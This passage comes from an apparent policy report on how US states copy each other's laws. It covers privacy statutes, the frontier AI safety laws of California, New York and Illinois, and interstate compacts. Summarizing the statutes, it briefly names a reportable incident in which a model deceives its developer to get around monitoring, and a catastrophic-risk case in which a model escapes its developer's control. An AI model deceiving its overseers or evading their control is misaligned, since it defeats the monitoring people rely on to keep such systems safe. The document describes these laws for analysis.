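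Opinions of the same text also changed quickly. Consumer Reports praised Connecticut's law when it passed in 2022. Two years later, two legal scholars called it a "mockery of the rule of law". A Consumer Reports representative has since said that the group supported the law only to prevent a weaker one.

Supporters say a company can build one compliance program and adjust it for each state. Byte Back describes the state laws as largely uniform and suggests they could become the basis of a federal law. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) also finds more common ground than difference. Solove's view carries some weight because he is a law professor who criticized the Commission's act as too vague. Carlyle argues that states could pass a basic law first and strengthen it later, as several have done. One clause of his bill lets people opt out of automated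 profiling in important decisions. States are now building on it with rules for AI in areas such as hiring and health care.

The cost of many different laws is less certain than the trade groups suggest. IAPP's *Projected $1T compliance costs for state privacy law patchwork* reports an estimate by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that 50 separate state laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure assumes a law in every state, and it is a poor guide to the cost of two dozen laws that share most of their text.

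### Drift among the copies

Coverage varies because legislators changed the thresholds. The 2021 bills covered companies with data on a minimum number of residents, which ranged from 25,000 to 100,000 (IAPP, 2021). Oklahoma's 2026 law sets the minimum at 100,000, or 25,000 if the company meets a further condition, according to the legal blog CyberAdviser (2026). Nebraska followed Texas in setting no minimum and exempting small businesses instead (McDermott Will & Emery, *Go Big Red! Nebraska Passes Consumer Data Privacy Law*, 2024). A mid-sized retailer with data on 60,000 people in each state could therefore be covered in Nebraska but not in Oklahoma.

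States also define "sale" differently. Virginia counts a transfer of data as a sale only if the company receives money for it. Most of the 2021 bills followed California, where anything of value is enough. Two companies that swap customer lists have sold data under California's definition but not under Virginia's.

Rights to sue have changed least. Most states still leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Vermont's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that let individuals sue large data holders over the handling of sensitive data, but the governor vetoed it after businesses campaigned against it.

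The biggest break with the template concerns *data minimization*, a limit on how much data a company may collect. The original Washington bill had no such standard. Later copies commonly address the subject, though Jerome complained in 2021 that large exceptions often undercut these provisions. Maryland's 2024 law is much stricter. Companies may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service that the consumer requested. They may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary for that purpose, and they may not sell it at all. Most other copies let a company use sensitive data once the consumer agrees, but it is unclear whether agreement makes any difference in Maryland.

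A company that follows Maryland's stricter rule in every state would also satisfy the looser limits elsewhere, so the rule adds to companies' duties without conflicting with other states' rules. Jerome made the same point about the first three state laws, which he said "simply stack on compliance requirements". But a company that wants to collect as much data as each state allows now needs a separate policy for Maryland.

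Amendments make state laws diverge even when they began with the same text. In 2024, New Hampshire copied Connecticut's law as it stood before Connecticut's 2023 amendments, so the two laws differed from the start. Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire changed their laws again in 2026.

Similar texts have not led to similar enforcement either. California's attorney general brought the only two new public enforcement actions that concluded under these laws in 2024, partly because most of the laws then in effect still gave companies time to fix violations before facing a penalty. Enforcement also depends on funding. Press reports in 2021 put Virginia's enforcement budget at $400,000, which Jerome estimated would pay for two junior lawyers and two investigations a year.

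### Why the Commission's act failed

Timing is only part of the explanation. The Commission began work in the same year as Carlyle, but his text was public from the start, and Virginia had enacted a version before the Commission's final vote. The Commission's act was not ready for legislatures until January 2022. Even then, 47 states had no broad privacy law and could have adopted the act.

By that time, legislators, lobbyists and company lawyers knew the terms of the California and Washington texts, and the Commission was asking them to learn new ones. In 2021, IAPP considered it unclear whether they would. Any state that chose the Commission's act would have been the first to use it. Legislators who preferred Virginia's could point to companies already preparing to comply, and their choice became easier to defend as more states copied that law.

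The act also had few organized supporters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) told the drafters that uniformity should be the goal but favored a national solution. The following year, the head of its privacy working group registered as a lobbyist in support of Virginia's bill. Consumer groups opposed both the act and the bill, so their opposition alone does not explain why only the bill spread.

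Organized support does not always get a bill passed, though. Microsoft supported the bill in Washington, where opponents were well organized, and it failed. Large software companies backed the Commission's software act, but only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Industry did best where it met little resistance, as in Virginia.

The Commission's act came late, was unfamiliar, had few groups lobbying for it, and offered consumers less than the laws it competed with, so the privacy case cannot show which of these disadvantages mattered most. An act that resembled Virginia's might have spread even in 2022. It is also unclear whether the same lobbying would work for frontier AI. Privacy laws affect retailers, hospitals and car makers in every state, so national trade groups could find local businesses to testify with them, but laws on frontier AI apply directly to only a few developers, most of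 them based in California.

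## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Legislators are copying each other's frontier AI laws, much as they copied the Washington privacy bill. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed safety laws that share most of their definitions and many whole sentences.

California acted first with its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, both take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois has postponed its most demanding requirements until 2028.

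### The shared text

All three laws cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes operations used in later work on the model, such as fine-tuning (extra training that adapts it to particular tasks). A company is a "large frontier developer", with additional duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

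The laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words, as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

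A large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the same ten topics in each state. For example, the framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its models inside the company. None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety for models, so a state can fine a developer for ignoring its own danger threshold but not for setting that threshold too high.

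Developers must also publish a short report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check what they disclose.

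The three laws also share a weakness. They require any company that trains a frontier model to report serious incidents, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A startup with $100 million in revenue that failed to report an incident would face no fine under those clauses.

### Deadlines, audits and penalties

The table shows the main differences between the laws. Its contents come from the statutes, except for California's start date, which is from UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

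| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Who receives ordinary reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
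| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Whistleblower protections** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Registration with the state** | No | Every two years | Every year |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

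All three states require developers to report the same four kinds of incident. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer suspects on Monday that a stolen model has caused a death, finds strong evidence on Tuesday and confirms it ten days later. New York's deadline would pass on Friday, but the developer could argue that California's 15 days began only when it confirmed the death.

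Under the 24-hour duty, the developer must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the agency that collects ordinary incident reports. New York and Illinois copied this rule from California almost verbatim.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may limit note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor examines whether the developer followed its framework and met its disclosure duties, a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

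The fines are small for companies of this size. A large developer that missed the ordinary deadline in all three states for reporting one incident would face combined fines of at most $3 million for a first violation, or 0.6 percent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large".

Some differences could grow without new legislation, because New York's office can require additional reports or publications by regulation, while SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state, and its act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating there.

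The copying left at least one mistake. The clause in SB 53 that keeps the quarterly summaries out of public records cites the section that requires them. New York moved the summaries to a different section when it adapted the text, but its secrecy clause still cites the part of the act that corresponds to California's. The intention is clear enough that a court would probably overlook the error.

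### How New York and Illinois came to match California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53, and the two texts differed much more then than they do now. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the New York bill would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The bill also used training cost to determine which models it covered. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the original maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

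California Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated an agreement with lawmakers to amend her state's bill, the RAISE Act. She signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

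The amendment to New York's RAISE Act repealed and replaced the original article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's language replaced much of the text. New York adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its fines to a tenth of their former level. The new text contains no ban on releasing dangerous models. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that other differences may still affect companies subject to both laws.

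Illinois's SB 315 combines elements of the California and New York laws. The bill had been idle for a year when its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Senate passed it ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House followed by 110 to 0. The 72-hour deadline, fines and registration scheme match New York's, and the whistleblower protections are close to California's. The audits are new, and advocates had sought them without success in California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

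Another Illinois bill, SB 3312, followed California's SB 53 even more closely. SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which has little to do with model safety. SB 3312 would have created an "ILCompute", which SB 315 left out.

CSIS finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also center on writing and publishing safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft bill in Congress closely tracks the three state laws.

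### The legislators' working group

Legislators were preparing to coordinate their AI bills before any of these laws passed. The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group brought together more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the think tank that convened it. The group held open meetings with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Connecticut state senator James Maroney chaired the bipartisan steering committee that chose the topics.

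Unlike the Uniform Law Commission, the group was a forum for exchanging ideas. Critics of state AI regulation nevertheless accused the think tank of importing European-style rules. It denied this and withdrew in February 2025 to protect its reputation for neutrality. It pointed out that Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, a member of the steering committee, had written his AI bill with a conservative policy group in his state.

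The working group's influence on the frontier laws is hard to establish. Its steering committee in 2024 included a New York senator and an official from California's privacy agency, but none of the lead sponsors of the three laws. The group's meetings probably helped legislators follow one another's bills. But New York's amendments came out of negotiations between the state's governor and lawmakers, and the think tank had left the group by then.

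### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI has an explicit strategy for making the state laws match, which its chief global affairs officer calls "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He published the article nine days after the Illinois governor signed SB 315. Under his plan, states create a national standard by passing laws that mirror each other, and Congress can later adopt their shared approach. Usually, Congress would set the standard and the states would follow it.

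OpenAI's Lehane wants states to align on three things: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He says California, New York and Illinois have aligned on the core elements, but only Illinois requires audits, so his list is better read as a goal than as a description of what the three states now share.

He also warns against "policy creep" and argues that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. He wants federal experts to test the most advanced models, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI.

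The plan relies on the same incentive as the game with texts A and B. Once California had enacted a law and companies had built their procedures around it, New York and Illinois gained by choosing a similar one.

California, New York and Illinois can set the terms for the whole country because a developer usually has one set of safety procedures. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their users are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) goes further, saying the three laws are already a national compliance standard in practice. That seems right for the published documents, since a framework posted online for California is visible in Ohio too. It is less true of enforcement, because Ohio's attorney general cannot fine a company for breaking an Illinois statute and Ohio residents have no state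 agency to receive an incident report.

### Objections to copying the template

Consumer groups complained that industry had written the state privacy laws. A similar worry about frontier AI is that a template developers favor will become the most that any state requires of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in 2025 that California's SB 53 was too weak to serve as a federal standard because it offers little recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act, which then still required reasonable safeguards and restricted dangerous releases. Harmonization has since weakened the RAISE Act, because New York dropped those requirements to match California more closely.

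The California Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks as an industry practice. SB 53 made this compulsory, which matters for companies that might otherwise disclose less. But the law also fits Schwartz and Scott's prediction that drafters tend to write rules that suit a dominant, well-informed group or stay close to existing practice.

The Illinois audits are evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Safety advocates wanted them, the legislature passed them almost unanimously, and OpenAI added audits to its list of elements that other states should copy. Amazon reportedly wrote Virginia's privacy bill, whereas OpenAI has publicly endorsed the approach that the states took. Lehane's warning about policy creep suggests that OpenAI would oppose further additions it does not want as a source of fragmentation.

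Free-market critics have the opposite concern, that states copy bad rules before anyone knows how they work. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* gives the example of a California law that requires large platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. R Street also put frontier safety laws on its "AI Terrible Ten" list of state policies, with the RAISE Act as the example.

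The labeling law is a different kind of rule, but frontier AI laws have the same timing problem. New York and Illinois could learn little from California's experience with SB 53, which had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed New York's amendment and less than five when the Illinois legislature voted. California does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

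A state that copies another's law also copies any mistake in its definition of a frontier model. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition that is too broad would burden relatively harmless models, while one that is too narrow would miss dangerous ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. New York's office can suggest updates in its first annual report, due in 2028, and the Illinois agency can do so in 2029. These bodies can only advise, so each legislature would have to pass its own amendment. If California changed its threshold first, the same model could count as a frontier model in Illinois but not in California.

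Some legislators are instead working from model AI bills promoted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. ALEC's Right to Compute Act would stop a state from restricting the lawful use of computing resources unless the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Montana enacted a similar law in 2025. If some states adopt ALEC's bills and others copy SB 53, the result could be two competing standards, each fairly uniform among the states that chose it.

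### How the equivalence clauses work

Each of the three laws also contains an equivalence clause that would let a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the corresponding state one, though no such federal rule exists yet. The procedure is much the same in all three states, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*.

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its requirements for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own.
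2. A developer declares to the agency that it will rely on the designated federal rule.
3. From then on, the state treats the developer as complying with the state requirements that the clause covers, as long as it follows the federal rule.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine.

The developer can withdraw its declaration. If the federal rule changes and no longer meets the conditions, California and New York must revoke their designations, and Illinois must post updated guidance.

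Under all three clauses, the designated document can be nonbinding federal guidance that "states" suitable standards. If a federal agency published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents and California designated it, a developer that declared its reliance on the guidance would have to follow it or risk a California fine.

The clause covers only incident reporting in California and New York. In Illinois, it covers the whole act, including safety frameworks and audits, but only if the federal rule deals with catastrophic risk in substantially the same way as the Illinois act and requires independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting. A federal rule on incident reporting alone could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

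Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may also protect the state laws in court. Judges sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law even though Congress did not say so, for instance because the two conflict. A state that accepts compliance with the federal rule gives judges less reason to do so. The clauses would not protect the state laws if Congress expressly preempted them.

### An example with a seven-day deadline

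Suppose Congress passes an act that requires developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within seven days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Suppose also that its definitions match those in the state laws and that it does not require audits.

California could designate the federal rule because its seven-day limit is stricter than California's 15-day limit. New York could not, because seven days is longer than its 72-hour limit, so the federal rule would be neither equivalent nor stricter. Illinois would have to refuse it for the same reason, and also because the rule does not require audits.

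A large developer then declares in California that it will rely on the federal rule. At noon on June 1, it discovers an incident that poses no imminent danger. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due at noon on June 4 and its federal report on June 8. It no longer has to meet California's own 15-day deadline, which would have been June 16.

The developer reports to New York and Illinois on time but does not file the federal report until June 10. Without the declaration, it would have had until June 16 to report to California. Because of the declaration, the late federal report also violates California law and could lead to a fine of up to $1 million. The declaration saved the developer one filing but moved its California deadline eight days earlier. Since it had to prepare reports for New York and Illinois by June 4, it would have done better to send California a copy of one of them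 that day.

The clauses that let states accept a federal rule would be more useful if that rule matched the strictest state's. If it set a 72-hour reporting deadline, California and New York could both accept it. If Congress also required audits and risk management similar to those in SB 315, Illinois could accept it too. One federal report would then satisfy all three states, although New York would still require a copy at the same time.

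### Whether one state accepts another's law

None of the three statutes accepts compliance with another state's law in place of compliance with its own. Their equivalence clauses cover only federal laws, regulations and guidance, and each act makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws. A developer that files a complete report in New York within 72 hours must still meet California's reporting duty, even though New York's deadline is much stricter.

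The Uniform Law Commission's privacy act was more open, since its equivalence clause also covered other states' laws. A similar clause for frontier AI would work only in some cases. California could accept New York's 72-hour rule, but New York could not accept California's longer 15-day deadline. Illinois and New York could probably accept each other's deadlines, but New York does not require an audit that Illinois could accept in place of its own.

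Illinois legislators have considered a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have treated a developer as complying with certain requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. SB 315 has no such provision for EU rules.

The lack of recognition matters less for what developers publish. All three laws allow a developer to include the required information about a new model in a larger document, such as the "system card" that companies often release with a model. One well-written system card can meet this requirement in all three states. Developers can't combine their confidential filings this way, so they must send quarterly summaries and incident reports to each state.

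States could reduce some of this duplication by sharing the reports they receive. New York's act lets its office pass incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", which appears to include agencies in other states. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois are narrower and mention the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a secure platform that state financial regulators already have. If Ohio had no frontier law, for example, its regulators could still learn of an incident soon after New York did. The developer would still have to report separately to California and Illinois.

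## Interstate compacts and their legal force

States that join an interstate compact give up some of their freedom to change the law on their own. California's legislature, by contrast, can change its frontier AI law at any time without consulting New York or Illinois, which based their own laws on its text. The Council of State Governments, which helps states draft compacts, counts more than 275 of them in its presentation *Interstate Compacts* (2024). The average state has enacted 43, with a range of 20 to 80.

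### A contract between legislatures

A compact forms much as a contract does. The first state to pass the text makes an offer, and a second state accepts by passing the same text. If the second state makes material changes to the text, there may be no agreement, so drafters sometimes list the changes they will allow. For example, the Washington State Legislature's *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact*, which enacts a compact on life insurance and similar products, allows a state to exclude long-term care insurance when it joins and specifies that this exclusion is not a material variance.

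A member cannot amend a compact alone, though it could amend a uniform act. Changes to the insurance compact take effect only after all members, currently 48, have enacted them.

A compact also limits what a member can do by ordinary legislation. In 1823 the Supreme Court refused to let Kentucky use a later statute to override its agreement with Virginia about land titles. In 1951 it reversed West Virginia's highest court, which had held that the state's constitution barred it from carrying out a compact on Ohio River pollution.

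If a member state breaks its promises under a compact, another member can sue it directly in the Supreme Court, but the compact's own agency may not be able to sue. In 1953 New York and New Jersey set up a joint commission to fight corruption at their shared port. When New Jersey passed a law in 2018 to leave, the commission sued in a federal trial court and won, but an appeals court reversed because states are generally immune from such suits. New York then sued in the Supreme Court, which temporarily barred New Jersey from leaving while it considered the case.

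### When Congress must consent

The Constitution forbids a state to enter into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. Read literally, this Compact Clause would require Ohio to get Congress's consent to buy a parcel of land from Oregon.

Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Virginia v. Tennessee* in 1893, courts have not read the Constitution's Compact Clause as requiring Congress to consent to every agreement between states. The two states had confirmed a surveyed boundary in 1803, and Virginia later tried to undo it, partly on the ground that Congress had never consented. The Court held that Congress had consented by implication, because it had used the line for years in organizing courts, elections and tax collection. Justice Field also wrote, though the decision did not depend on it, that the clause covers only combinations that increase the states'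 political power in a way that may encroach on federal supremacy. One of his examples of an agreement that needs no consent was a plan to drain a malarial district on a shared border.

Field's remark became the governing test in the 1970s. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). Twenty-one states had joined a compact meant to make their taxes on interstate businesses more uniform, and its commission could audit companies on a state's behalf. Congress had not consented to the compact, despite repeated requests from its supporters. U.S. Steel and other large companies argued that the compact was therefore void.

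The Court upheld the compact for three reasons:

- It gave the member states no power that each did not already have on its own.
- The states had delegated no sovereign power to the commission, whose regulations were only advice until a state adopted them.
- Any state could leave at any time.

The companies had also complained that states acting together would have more bargaining power over them. The Court accepted that this might be true but held it irrelevant, because the test concerns the states' power in relation to the federal government.

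The justices also said that states that pass matching statutes with reciprocal duties face the same test as states that sign an agreement called a compact. In practice the test is easy to pass. The Court pointed to its 1959 ruling on a uniform act that lets a judge in one state summon witnesses from another. Forty-one states and Puerto Rico had enacted that act without asking Congress.

Crocker (2023), in *A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality*, points out that the Supreme Court has never struck down an arrangement between states under the Compact Clause. She thinks the Court has in effect read the clause out of the Constitution. The Court's test, whether an agreement interferes with federal supremacy, adds little because ordinary preemption rules would already invalidate such an agreement. She proposes that Congress create an optional procedure in which states report their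 agreements and may treat Congress's silence as consent.

### What consent adds

States sometimes seek congressional consent they may not need, because it can make a compact federal law. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), a New Jersey prosecutor wanted to try Adams, who was serving a sentence in Pennsylvania. Both states belonged to the Interstate Agreement on Detainers, a compact on transferring prisoners who face charges elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Adams that he had a right to a hearing before the transfer.

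The U.S. Supreme Court has held that congressional consent turns an interstate compact into federal law if Congress could legislate on its subject. Federal courts therefore have final authority over the meaning of such a compact, and a member state cannot adopt its own narrower reading. The compact also overrides conflicting state statutes.

Congress's consent to a compact can be very general. The Supreme Court found it in a 1934 act that approved, in advance, any agreement between states to cooperate against crime. Congress can also attach conditions to its consent, so a state that wants its compact to have the force of federal law may have to accept federal terms.

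### Leaving a compact

A compact may be easy to leave even if it counts as federal law. The 1953 compact between New York and New Jersey over their shared port had no clause on withdrawal, and New York lost its case to stop New Jersey from leaving. New Jersey considered the compact's commission outdated and said that by 2018 its side of the harbor had more than 80 percent of the work hours.

In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let New Jersey withdraw from its compact with New York. The Court treated the compact as a contract and applied the usual rule that either party can end a contract that requires ongoing performance and has no end date. It added that states do not easily give up their sovereignty and should not be presumed to have given a neighbor a permanent veto.

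The ruling does not cover compacts that set boundaries, divide water or convey property. States can also write their own exit terms. The Snake River Compact, for instance, stays in force until both legislatures end it and Congress consents, and members of the Delaware River Basin Compact agreed to stay for 100 years. A compact on AI safety would call for continuing regulation, so without an exit clause it would presumably fall under the New Jersey rule.

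### Three designs

Some compacts rely only on members' promises to each other, with no central agency to supervise them. Under the detainer agreement, Pennsylvania hands over a prisoner whom New Jersey wants to try, but each state keeps its own criminal law. The Driver License Compact, under which states report traffic convictions to each other, works similarly.

Other compacts require members to recognize each other's licenses. The Nurse Licensure Compact began operating in 2000 and now has more than 40 members. A nurse who lives in a member state can get a multistate license there and treat patients in all the others, in person or remotely. The patient's state sets the rules of practice and can bar the nurse from working there, but only the home state can revoke the license. A revised compact took effect in 2018 and set common minimum requirements for a multistate license, such as a criminal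 background check. Some states had been reluctant to trust other members' licensing boards without such requirements. The revision also created a commission with power to make rules, which cover how the license works and not how nurses should practice.

The license is easy to use, but it does not seem to have made many nurses more mobile. DePasquale and Stange (2016), in *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, compared states that joined at different times, using data on more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers. They found no increase in nurses' labor supply or mobility after a state joined, even in counties that bordered another member state.

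Johnson and Kleiner (2020), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, suggest a reason. Across 22 licensed occupations, people whose exams were specific to one state moved between states 36 percent less than people in other occupations. Johnson and Kleiner found no such effect in occupations with national exams, which include nursing. The compact may therefore have removed a barrier that was already low. DePasquale and Stange's data predate the 2018 revision and the growth of remote care during the pandemic, when a multistate license was probably worth more.

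The third design gives a joint commission the power to make rules that bind the member states. The insurance compact is the clearest example, and its structure is the closest to what a compact on a nationally sold product would need.

### One approval for many states

An insurer that wants to sell a new life insurance policy nationwide would ordinarily submit it to each state's insurance department for approval. Under the compact, it can instead file once with the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission. If the commission's staff find that the policy meets a uniform standard, the insurer can sell it in every member state where it holds a license, and no state reviews the wording again. An insurer can still file with states individually, in which case each state's own law applies.

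Each member has one vote, cast by its chief insurance regulator. A new standard must win the support of two thirds of a 14-member management committee and then two thirds of all members. The six largest markets have guaranteed seats on the committee. The standard takes effect 90 days later at the earliest.

A state can opt out of a standard through legislation or through a regulation issued by its insurance department. To opt out by regulation, the department must notify the commission within ten business days of the standard's adoption and find, on evidence, that the standard would not reasonably protect the state's residents. The standard applies in the state until the opt-out takes effect, unless the commission grants a delay. The Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report* mentions two opt-outs that year, by North Dakota on group disability insurance and by Oregon on a type of annuity.

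By the end of 2025 the commission had approved about 15,770 products, replacing nearly 560,000 separate state filings, or roughly 35 per product. Its members are 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. California, Florida and New York have never joined, so insurers must still deal separately with three of the four most populous states. Review is fairly quick for experienced companies, with filings in the expedited program taking an average of 11.5 business days this year (Insurance Compact, 2026).

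### *Amica v. Wertz*

The commission's standards have the force of law in member states, but a Colorado case raised doubts about whether they could override a statute. In January 2014 Amica sold Martin Fisher a $500,000 life insurance policy that excluded death by suicide in the first two years, as the commission's standard allowed. A Colorado statute limits such exclusions to one year. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, in the policy's second year, and Amica refused to pay the beneficiary, Michael Wertz.

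A federal trial judge ruled for Amica. The federal appeals court then asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state's legislature could give an interstate agency the power to contradict a state statute. The Colorado Supreme Court held in *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020) that the legislature could not. Under Colorado's constitution, only the legislature can make law. It can let an agency fill in details but not contradict a statute, and the court saw no reason to treat an interstate agency differently from a state one.

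Amica replied that the legislature could have opted out of the standard. The court rejected this argument because an opt-out works only for the future and would leave the improper standard in force until it took effect. The vote held by Colorado's insurance commissioner did not solve the problem, because a commissioner cannot repeal a statute either.

Amica had also cited cases in which compacts overrode state law. The Colorado Supreme Court distinguished them because Congress had consented to all of those compacts, which made them federal law, and it limited its ruling to compacts without such consent. Courts elsewhere have held that compacts without congressional consent also prevail over conflicting state statutes, so the question remains open in most states.

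The parties settled before the federal appeals court could rule. The insurance commission then argued in the Insurance Compact's *Position Statement 1-2022* (2022) that Congress had already consented through a 2006 act, which authorized the District of Columbia to join an insurance compact and delegate the necessary power to its commission. The argument is plausible, given how little Congress had to do in *Virginia v. Tennessee* and *Cuyler*. But it is the agency's own view of its powers, and the 2006 act approved only one jurisdiction's entry, so a court could reasonably decide that the act gave no consent for the states.

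In practice, the commission gave way to Colorado's law. The Insurance Compact's *Briefing Sheet on Draft Amendments to Address Colorado Statutory Conflict* (2022) proposed keeping the two-year limit except where state law sets a shorter one. The commission adopted the change along with its position statement. This makes the rules less uniform, but policyholders in Colorado keep the protection their legislature chose.

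South Carolina left the insurance compact over a different conflict. The commission can approve increases of less than 15 percent in the price of long-term care insurance, but a new South Carolina law required the state's own insurance director to rule on all of them. ThinkAdvisor's *South Carolina Withdraws From Interstate Insurance Compact* (2022) reports that members voted in December 2021 to keep the commission's rule. South Carolina repealed its compact statute in May 2022. The state, which had helped found the compact, was the first to withdraw, according to Hilton's *ACLI 'disappointed' by South Carolina decision to leave compact* (2022). Products approved before the withdrawal remained approved there, so companies did not have to pull policies from the market.

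### From draft to operation

The Council of State Governments divides the making of a compact into stages. An advisory group of about 20 officials and experts recommends what the compact should contain, and a team of five to eight drafts it. After states and interested groups comment, supporters take the final text to legislatures. The compact takes effect once a set number of states have enacted it. Its commission, if it has one, then has to hire staff and write rules.

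The time a compact takes to start operating varies widely. The tax compact was ready in 1966 and in force by August 1967, when the seventh state joined. The insurance compact took longer because it needed 26 states, or states with more than 40 percent of the premiums, before its commission could approve anything. Colorado and Utah enacted it in 2004. Alaska became the 26th state in May 2006, after three years of lobbying, according to Insurance Journal (2006). The commission accepted its first filings in June 2007. It then borrowed from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners until 2012 to cover its costs, and made its first repayment in 2020.

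Both compacts were partly a response to the prospect of federal action. Congress was studying national rules for state taxes on interstate business while the tax compact was being drafted, and insurance regulators wanted to head off a plan to let life insurers choose a federal charter instead of state regulation. An invitation from Congress seems to have had less effect. Congress authorized states to form compacts for approving new power lines in 2005, but the Council of State Governments did not finish a text until 2012.

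## The Driver License Compact

The Driver License Compact relies on its members, 47 states and the District of Columbia, to report traffic convictions to each other and act on the serious ones. Even with so many members, much of the system that now tracks drivers rests on federal law. After a fatal crash in 2019, investigators found tens of thousands of notices from other states that Massachusetts had never processed.

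### Several licenses, several records

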